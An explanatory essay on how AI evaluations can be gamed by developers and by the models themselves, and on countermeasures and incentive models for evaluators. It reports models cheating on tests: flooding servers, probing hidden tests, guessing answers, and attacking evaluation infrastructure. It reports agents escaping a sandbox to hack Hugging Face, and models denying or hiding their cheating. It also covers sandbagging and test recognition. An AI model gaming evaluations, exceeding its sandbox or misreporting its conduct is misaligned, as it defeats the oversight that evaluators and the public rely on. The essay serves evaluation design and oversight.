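# Designing AI evaluation regimes that the evaluated developer cannot easily game

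## What AI evaluations decide and why developers have reason to game them

An AI evaluation is a test or structured measurement of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Companies, governments and independent organisations run evaluations mainly on frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the state of the art. The results have begun to influence whether a company releases a model and which safeguards it adds before release. A decision that depends on an evaluation result is called a gate. A gate gives the developer a reason to care about the result itself, and the developer can usually change the result without changing how capable or dangerous the model is. Gaming means improving an evaluation result without improving what the evaluation is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intended it.

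### What an evaluation measures

A capability evaluation measures the most that a system can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and tests whether a model placed inside them can break through the defences. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what the models can do but not what an ordinary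 user could get out of them.

Behaviour evaluations test what a system tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. A model that can break into a network, for example, may never do so unasked. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment (the training that is supposed to give a model the aims its developer wants), their successors' alignment, or the mechanisms that keep them under control. The team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

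Solving Zero Energy proves that a model can solve it, but a clean record in a behaviour test shows only that the model behaved well in the situations the testers devised. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

### How a result becomes a gate

The basic tool is the capability threshold. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay from the institute's first year, defines a threshold as a capability that points to severe risk, that evaluators can test for, and that should trigger action to reduce the risk. Ideally, the evaluator attaches a set of tests to each threshold and states in advance which results count as crossing it. Developers write similar thresholds into their safety frameworks, which are policies that commit a company to stronger safeguards, or to withholding a model, once tests show a given capability. Under these frameworks,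 the company usually chooses the test, runs it and acts on the result.

A threshold triggers a response when an evaluation finds evidence of danger. Certifying a system as safe would require confident evidence of safety, and AISI thought at the time that the science was too young to provide it. Anyone who treats a pass as a safety certificate therefore expects more from the test than its makers did.

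Gates imposed from outside the company are at an early stage. On 29 September 2026, six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety practices. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies later agreed to deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each must hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place a month later, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the first commitment by signing a contract, whatever the audit finds.

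A separate federal framework, also voluntary, provides for tests of advanced models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House finalised it in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September, so outsiders could not see what would count as a good result. California and dozens of countries are seeking mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

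Buyers can hold AI systems to a standard without a new regulator, by declining to purchase those that fall short. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments write audit requirements into their procurement rules, with the strictest ones for areas such as health and defence. It also recommends giving insurers and investors reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist. For a developer selling to buyers with these requirements, a favourable audit would lead directly to revenue.

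### Who evaluates whom

Developers test their own models during training and before release. They know the systems best, but they also have the most to gain from a good result. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies "grading their own homework" have a mixed record in many other industries.

Private evaluators supply a second opinion. METR, a research organisation that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, recently assessed how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its development of new models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. A newer arrangement places them inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce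 and Goodfire as the first participants. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own behaviour tests capture deception, manipulation and similar conduct. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the access fell well short of the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

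Government bodies can add national security knowledge that private testers lack. The two best known are Britain's AISI and its smaller US counterpart, which was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could soften its findings. AISI's larger budget does not guarantee it access to new models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a newspaper report that the US administration had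 asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and then dropped the request.

In most of these arrangements, the developer keeps some control over the test. Brundage and colleagues write that when companies give outsiders non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

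### Goodhart's law

Suppose a call centre starts paying its staff a bonus for short calls. Before the bonus, a short call was a fair sign of good service, because staff who knew the product solved problems quickly. Now staff can earn the bonus either by learning the product or by transferring difficult callers to another department. The average call gets shorter either way, and a manager who looks only at the average cannot tell which has happened. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is this tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people are rewarded for doing well on it.

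*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models gaming as a shift of effort from qualities that a fixed evaluation doesn't measure to those it does. The remedy in that model is to measure more qualities. For example, a call centre that also counted repeat calls would reduce the incentive for needless transfers. The paper also conjectures that a sufficiently capable AI system could degrade the evaluation itself, so that what the evaluation effectively covers would depend on the system being tested. Developers can do something similar through their influence over the scope of outside assessments.

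How far a score drifts from the quality it is meant to measure depends on optimization pressure, meaning the effort, computing power and number of attempts that go into raising the score. A model's score can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is the quality of interest and ξ is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a chance resemblance between the questions and the training data. A developer who trains many versions and keeps the top scorer selects for high ξ as well as high G. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves with variances V(G) and V(ξ), the share of the winner's lead over the average version that reflects real quality is, on average, V(G) / (V(G) + V(ξ)). If the variances are equal, half the lead comes from ξ on average.

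In that case more attempts still bring some real improvement. But if extreme values of ξ are more common than extreme values of G, the highest scores come mostly from ξ, and further selection brings almost no real improvement. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that this is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, whose tests leave so many qualities unmeasured, and that nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point is. It also argues that when a score omits something important, optimization can sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in the score. Its example is an AI agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and learned to circle forever collecting points instead of finishing the race. These results concern what strong optimization pressure can do, and evaluators still have to measure how far a particular test has already drifted from what it is meant to measure.

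A widely used classification by Manheim and Garrabrant separates four ways for a measure to fail:

- Regressive failure is the selection of luck along with quality, as in the algebra above.
- Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that held among ordinary scores breaks down among very high ones.
- Causal failure occurs when someone raises the measure by a route that never affected the goal.
- Adversarial failure occurs when someone with other aims exploits the measure.

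Only the last of these requires an opponent, so gaming does not require bad faith. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against using the labels as diagnoses, because cases from language models are only possible analogues and putting one in a category does not establish the mechanism behind it.

### Improvement, gaming and the two directions of pressure

A developer who responds to a test may also make a better model. AISI counts it as a benefit of outside testing that developers can strengthen their safeguards after learning which attacks succeeded. If the repaired model also resists similar attacks that the developer has never seen, the higher score reflects an improvement. If it refuses the exact wording in the feedback but complies with a paraphrase, the developer has gamed the test, perhaps unknowingly. A higher score reflects a better model only if the gain carries over to new test material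 and to ordinary use. Evaluators can make a similar mistake during elicitation, the work of drawing out a system's strongest performance through better prompts, extra training or added tools. AISI notes that doing this work on the same tasks that produce the final score will overstate a model's capabilities, so it keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

Developers want high scores on usefulness, which attract customers, and high scores on safety, which reassure regulators and buyers. They may want low scores on dangerous capabilities, since a strong result on a test like Zero Energy may bring demands for new safeguards, closer scrutiny or a delayed release. But a company that sells security tools may want to advertise the same result.

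A low score is also easier to produce than a high one, because a model has to get a hard task right to score well, while someone can lower the score just by trying less hard. A poor result can therefore come from a weak model, a hurried tester or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone. AISI admitted in its first year that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit the best performance a well-motivated user might reach. It also already listed as a concern that someone might manipulate AI systems to fail specific tests.

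AISI's early pilot scheme began with automated tests that took a few days. Concerning or surprising findings led to one to two weeks of further work, including manual testing, and serious findings there led to several weeks of expert probing. A low score in the first few days could therefore spare a developer the expert probing. AISI itself named false negatives in the lighter tests as an open problem.

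### Two parties that can game a test

The developer chooses the training data, the version to submit and how much effort to put into elicitation, and it can use each choice to game the evaluation. The model is a second possible source of gaming. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that a grader scores highly more likely, so a model can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. Joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that, as this training proceeds, models can increasingly follow the grader's preferences over the user's instructions, and even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. The two sources can also reinforce each other, because a developer that keeps the highest-scoring version may be selecting the one that is best at passing tests.

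An evaluation regime has to handle gaming by both the model and the developer, since a defence against one may not stop the other. An honest developer may open its records and still submit a model that behaves well only when it is being graded. The evaluator then needs tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or access to the model's internal workings. A dishonest developer may submit a well-behaved model and sell a different one, which even a realistic test would not reveal. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Current practice reaches the lowest level, so evaluators still depend heavily on what the developer tells them.

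Evaluation regimes can use five kinds of countermeasure against gaming. Secret questions, replaced before they leak or stop being useful, keep a developer from training its model on the answers. Unannounced tests leave no time to prepare a special system, and after release they can catch a product that complies only in the laboratory, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Adversarial evaluators look for failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. Liability for outcomes makes the developer pay when its product does harm, even if the product passed every test.

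## Listing the ways a test can be gamed

Different countermeasures stop different attacks, so a designer needs a list of attacks before choosing countermeasures. A practical way to make the list is to follow an evaluation from beginning to end and note each decision the developer makes, from choosing training data to publishing the result. For each attack, the designer should also record how much money and effort it takes and what trace it leaves. An inspector can deter an attack that leaves records, but the rules have to make an attack impossible if it takes little money or effort and leaves no records.

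### Training on test material

The simplest way to game a test is to add its questions, their answers or close variants to the training data. This takes almost no effort when the questions are public, and it can happen by accident when a developer trains on text gathered from the web. Outsiders seldom see the training data, where the direct evidence is, but evaluators can look for indirect signs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends checking whether a model reproduces details specific to a task before solving it. A sharp fall in the score on newly written questions of equal difficulty is another sign.

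A developer can also train for a test without seeing any of its questions. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half the time. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that HCAST, which supplies many of METR's tasks, has public descriptions of what each one involves. By the essay's count, METR had only six samples between two and four hours long, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise its model's time horizon by training heavily on such contests, without improving the model generally. METR has since enlarged the collection, but the method would work on any test with few tasks and a known subject. It takes only an ordinary training run, and an auditor searching the training data would find no copied questions. The sign of it is a large gain on the tested skill and little gain on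 neighbouring ones.

### Submitting many variants and publishing the best

A developer can have several versions of a model scored and publish only the highest result. Developers usually finish training with several candidates anyway, so the only extra cost is the evaluator's fee. The evaluator can detect this from its log of submissions, but the public can't if the developer is able to withdraw the lower scores.

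In the simplest case, all N versions are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one. The advantage is then the average value of the highest of the N errors, ∫ x N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

| Versions tested | Average error in the best score, in standard deviations |
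|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A model that answers 70% of questions correctly has about a one in six chance of passing a 100-question test with a pass mark of 75, since the standard deviation of its score is about 4.6 points. If a developer submits ten equally accurate versions and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 83%, and the best score averages 77. If all the versions answer the same questions, their scores are correlated and the gain is smaller. Most of the advantage comes from the first few attempts, so a limit on submissions has to be very low to help much. Even with a limit of three, the best score averages 0.85 standard deviations above the model's true accuracy.

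*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. The study drew on 2 million comparisons and covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish the score of just one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

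To estimate the benefit, the researchers simulated variants whose scores scattered around 1200. They report that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere in the paper they give a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. By the formula above, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The simulation therefore shows the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* similarly objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

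Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live arena. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the gap is ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals extend about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise. With the same standard error, publishing the best of ten identical copies would raise the score by about 17 points on average, and the best of 27 by about 22.

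The organisers' stronger point is that the arena keeps collecting votes. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes halve the bias from choosing the best-scoring version, and votes cast after the choice eventually make it negligible. A gate rarely has this protection, because it relies on a result from one date and the model goes on sale the next. A designer can get a similar effect by letting developers choose their best version on one set of questions and then scoring that version once on a fresh set.

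Real variants also differ in quality. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note of the organisers' objections, argues that finding the better version is part of what a benchmark is for. That is fair if the arena rewards the qualities users need, but a developer who selects on arena votes may get a model that wins more votes but is otherwise no better.

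Every private variant collects visitors' prompts, which the developer can use for training. Submitting three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% arena data. Against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

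LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so it does not show what would happen on the arena itself. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the arena's human rankings, but a correlation found among ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on arena prompts. The experiment is good evidence that access to test-like data can inflate a score, but weaker evidence of how much it inflated anyone's arena ranking.

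Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which builds the Aya models and competes on the arena, so they had an interest in the outcome. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals. The researchers disclose all this in the paper. LMArena denies favouring anyone. It says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Equal access would remove the unfairness between companies but leave every published score biased upwards. Singh and colleagues want the arena to publish every submitted score permanently and to cap private variants, for instance at three at a time. LMArena offered to label a score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, if more than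 ten variants had been tested in parallel.

### Special versions and weakened models

A developer can tune one version of a model for the test and release another. This takes an extra round of training, and the developer risks embarrassment if someone compares the two. A comparison would reveal the switch because the versions will answer the same prompts differently, though they are supposed to be identical. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena differed from the one it released, and the arena had no check that the two matched.

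On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer may want a low score. The easiest way to get one is to leave something out, such as a useful tool, advice on how to set up the model, or enough computing time. This doesn't require altering the model, and the omission looks like an attempt to save money or time. OpenAI reports how much such choices matter. In one of AISI's cyber ranges, increasing a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness, the software through which a model acts during a test, condensed earlier work so that the relevant parts stayed available to the model.

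An evaluator can expose this kind of weakening by plotting the score against the budget. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, the result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Evaluators can also run the model in the setup customers use. For this reason, OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding tool. Refusals are a different problem, because a model that declines a hacking task scores the same as one that cannot do it. Evaluators therefore need a version of the model that does not refuse, and a count of the tasks that any refusals spoiled.

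### Scope, evaluator and publication

The remaining attacks need no engineering. A developer can narrow the scope of an evaluation by agreeing to tests only where it expects to do well. For example, it could let outsiders test a chatbot in English and then sell an agent that operates customers' computers in twenty languages. This takes some negotiation, and the evidence is the difference between the system described in the evaluation contract and the product on sale. Readers can see that difference only if the report specifies exactly what the evaluator tested and what was off limits.

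A developer that can choose its evaluator can look for a lenient one. This is another form of best-of-N selection, applied to evaluators instead of models. If five equally competent evaluators would reach varying verdicts, the most favourable one averages 1.16 standard deviations too high, even if none of the evaluators is biased. The developer doesn't have to pay for five full evaluations, because preliminary conversations may reveal which evaluators are likely to be strict. Signs of this practice include abandoned contracts, sudden changes of evaluator, and evaluators who almost never fail a client.

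A developer can withhold a bad result without penalty if its contract gives it control over publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. OpenAI had the same right over the report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR (2026) still announced that it had detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same harness. The right of approval did not suppress that finding, but outsiders could not know about a report that OpenAI had declined to approve. A missing result is only weak evidence of suppression, since there may be other reasons for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several models without estimates and explains that the organisation has limited capacity. A register that records each evaluation when it begins would let outsiders see when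 a report failed to appear.

### Gaming that nobody ordered

A model can also cheat on a test without any instruction from its developer. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report what CAISI found when it searched its old test logs for such cheating. They count as cheating any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. They call it solution contamination when the model finds an answer that should not have been available to it, and grader gaming when the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

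On Cybench, a set of old hacking contests, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from looking up solutions online. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a known flaw in a piece of software, 4.8% of the logs contained a success that came from cheating. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a server a specially crafted request that would trap it in an endless loop. Instead, GPT-4o flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the grader accepted this as a solution. Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. Every model in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess the secret answer string on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited loopholes in the same few tasks, so repairing those tasks would remove much of the problem.

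AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts attempts to cheat. The models had to hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string, while staying within a defined scope and following a set of rules. No prompt encouraged them to cheat. A second language model read the full record of each run and flagged actions that were outside the scope or against the rules. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases people had found by hand. It may still have missed some cheating, so the rates are lower bounds.

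The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate of attempts for each of the five models, taken from AISI's charts: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points even if the runs were independent, and the order of the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the test software for the answer. AISI reviews its transcripts by hand and, to the best of its knowledge, successful cheating has not inflated its published results.

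When asked, most models would not admit to cheating, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's own, more cautious account is that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to whether they had cheated. Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write down, left none in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. Evaluators therefore need the record of what the model did, which AI judges can help them read. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of catching cheating on programming tasks and found that an AI judge worked very well in clear cases, while extra hidden tests added little.

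A model can also cheat by attacking systems outside the test. AISI once misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

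Successful cheating can change a result enough to change a decision. GPT-5.4's successes initially implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers at METR then found that some of those successes came from reward hacking (earning the score through a shortcut instead of doing the task). Excluding them reduced the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. The model would have been above a ten-hour threshold before the review and below it afterward. The review is laborious because METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs, then searches the runs with language models, with keywords and by hand, and has several people check anything suspicious. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

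For GPT-5.6 Sol, even this procedure failed to produce a usable number. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that Sol sometimes made intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were, and in another case extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. Its score was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, and as high as 270 hours or more under other treatments. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considered no figure in this range reliable. Counting every cheat as a failure can also understate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task honestly. The designer should set the counting rule before the test so that a developer can't argue afterward for whichever treatment suits it.

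Evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. NIST's *Background*, part of CAISI's account, cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI saw no such trend and attributes much of the variation in cheating to how developers train their models. So a developer can influence how often its models cheat, even if it didn't order them to.

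Developers differ widely in how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan measures this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that it launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

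OpenAI's newest models have the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's test, only months after GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record for cheating. Training may have made the models cheat less. But Gray Swan's everyday chores may also prompt less cheating than METR's long software tasks, or the newer models may behave better because they recognise a test. Cheating rates are now public and buyers can use them to compare developers, which gives developers a reason to optimise for them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data.

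## Working out when gaming pays

The cost of an attack and the traces it leaves help to determine whether a developer gains by using it. Take a developer whose model would fail an honest evaluation. It can accept the failure and earn nothing from the model, or it can game the evaluation. Let G be the value of a false pass, C the cost of gaming, p the chance that the regulator detects it and F the penalty. If detection costs the developer both the pass and the penalty, its expected profit from gaming is

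(1 − p)G − pF − C.

Gaming therefore pays unless p exceeds (G − C)/(G + F). The table applies this condition to a false pass worth $1 billion that costs $20 million to obtain.

| Penalty | Detection rate needed to deter gaming |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| $1 million | 97.9% |
| $10 million | 97.0% |
| $1 billion | 49.0% |
| $4 billion | 19.6% |

The value of the pass, the cost of gaming and the two largest penalties are invented, but the $1 million penalty is real. It comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original caps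 were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The cut hardly matters in this example, because both sets of caps are tiny compared with the value of the pass. Even ten violations at the current maximum would cost $28 million and leave the necessary detection rate at 95%. The act doesn't list gaming as a violation, but it prohibits false or misleading statements about risk, and publishing a gamed result might count as one.

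With a penalty this small, nearly all the deterrence comes from losing the pass. If the developer could keep its $1 billion after being caught, a $1 million penalty would not deter gaming at any detection rate, and a $4 billion penalty would require a detection rate of 24.5%. This is roughly the situation when a regulator finds gaming only after the product has earned its money.

A developer gains less from gaming if its model might pass honestly. If the probability of an honest pass is h, gaming pays only when p is below ((1 − h)G − C)/(G + F). Under the $1 million penalty, the detection rate needed is 98% for a developer with no chance of passing honestly, 48% for one with an even chance, and 8% for one with a 90% chance. Auditors should therefore look hardest at passes that seemed unlikely from earlier results.

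### What detection rate to expect

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a condition of the same form to companies that handle personal data, and calculates how often an ordinary audit might catch a fault. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls, and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of catching any given fault. Over three annual audits the chance rises to 69%. In the $1 billion example, a 32% detection rate would require a penalty of about $2.1 billion, and 69% would require about $430 million. The $430 million figure is optimistic because it assumes that a developer caught in the third year forfeits everything it earned in the first two. It also assumes that each audit is a fresh chance to find the fault, which is untrue if the auditor's method cannot reveal that kind of gaming.

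The detection rate also depends on how often the auditor chooses to look. When developers rarely game, auditors have little reason to pay for audits, but when they stop looking, gaming becomes profitable again. In the inspection game, the standard model of this contest, auditors look just often enough for gaming to break even, and developers game just often enough for an audit to be worth its cost. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, always finds gaming, and is worth $20 million to the auditor when it does. Developers then game 10% of the time, whether the penalty is $1 million or $4 billion. The larger penalty only lets the auditor look less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system and its auditor. It also cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded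 to them more than the theory predicts.

A regulator can avoid the paradox by committing to an audit rate before developers decide what to do, for instance through a protected budget. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether developers have removed data from a model on request, assumes that neither side sees the other's choice, because real audits are often unannounced. But a regulator can keep the dates and targets secret and still publish how many audits it will carry out.

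### What the condition leaves out

Some omissions make the condition too pessimistic. Customers may leave a company they suspect of cheating, even without proof. Executives who could go to prison may refuse to take part in a scheme that would profit the company, because shareholders cannot bear that penalty for them. Damages and insurance costs can also add to F.

Unclear standards of proof favour the developer. New York's act, for example, exempts statements about risk that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a developer could describe much of the gaming in this field as an honest choice of test settings. Suppose the regulator can prove only half of the gaming it detects. If it can still withdraw the pass every time it detects gaming, the detection rate needed under the $4 billion penalty rises from about 20% to 33%. If withdrawing the pass requires the same proof as the fine, the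 rate rises to 39%. A designer should therefore let the regulator withdraw a pass on weaker evidence than it needs for a fine.

The condition also assumes that a developer weighs the profit and decides to game. A developer that contaminates its training data by accident makes no such calculation, but a penalty can still make it worthwhile for the developer to search the data beforehand.

### Measured and unmeasured work

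Penalties do little to deter a developer from working hard on what the evaluation measures and neglecting everything else, since this usually breaks no rule. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why strong rewards encourage such neglect. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only imperfect measures of the results and pays a wage plus a bonus proportional to those measures. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on test scores in basic skills, while no test measures how well pupils learn to think for themselves.

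With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

α = (B₁ − B₂k₁₂/k₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(k₁₁ − k₁₂²/k₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The k terms are second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort, r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the measure. The ratio k₁₂/k₂₂ is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the denominator is one. In that case, if both tasks are equally valuable and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other, the best bonus is half the value of the measured work. If the unmeasured task is instead twice as valuable as the measured one, the best bonus is zero. When the tasks help each other, k₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

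Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that the best contract is sometimes a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. This is true when the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work and the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring. Any bonus, however small, would then draw all the effort to the measured task. Without a bonus, the worker is still willing to do some work and has no reason to object to dividing it as the employer prefers.

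A regulator cannot put a developer on a fixed wage, but it can apply the same logic. When an evaluation misses something essential, the regulator should make less depend on the score, or measure the missing quality before making the gate stricter. They also show that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure, which is why firms limit the outside work of employees whose output they cannot easily assess. A regulator could likewise let a developer sell an AI system only for the uses that the evaluation covered.

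### Announcing what will be tested

An evaluator that cannot test everything has to decide whether to reveal what it will test. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, studied this question using the example of speeding drivers. Suppose the police can patrol 20 of a road's 100 miles, and speeding along any one mile is worth $15 to a driver. If the patrols are secret and the fine is $100, the expected fine is $20 a mile, so drivers obey the limit everywhere. If the patrols are secret and the fine is $50, the expected fine is only $10 a mile, so drivers speed everywhere. In that case the police do better to announce where the patrols are, because drivers will then slow down on those 20 miles, where the fine is certain.

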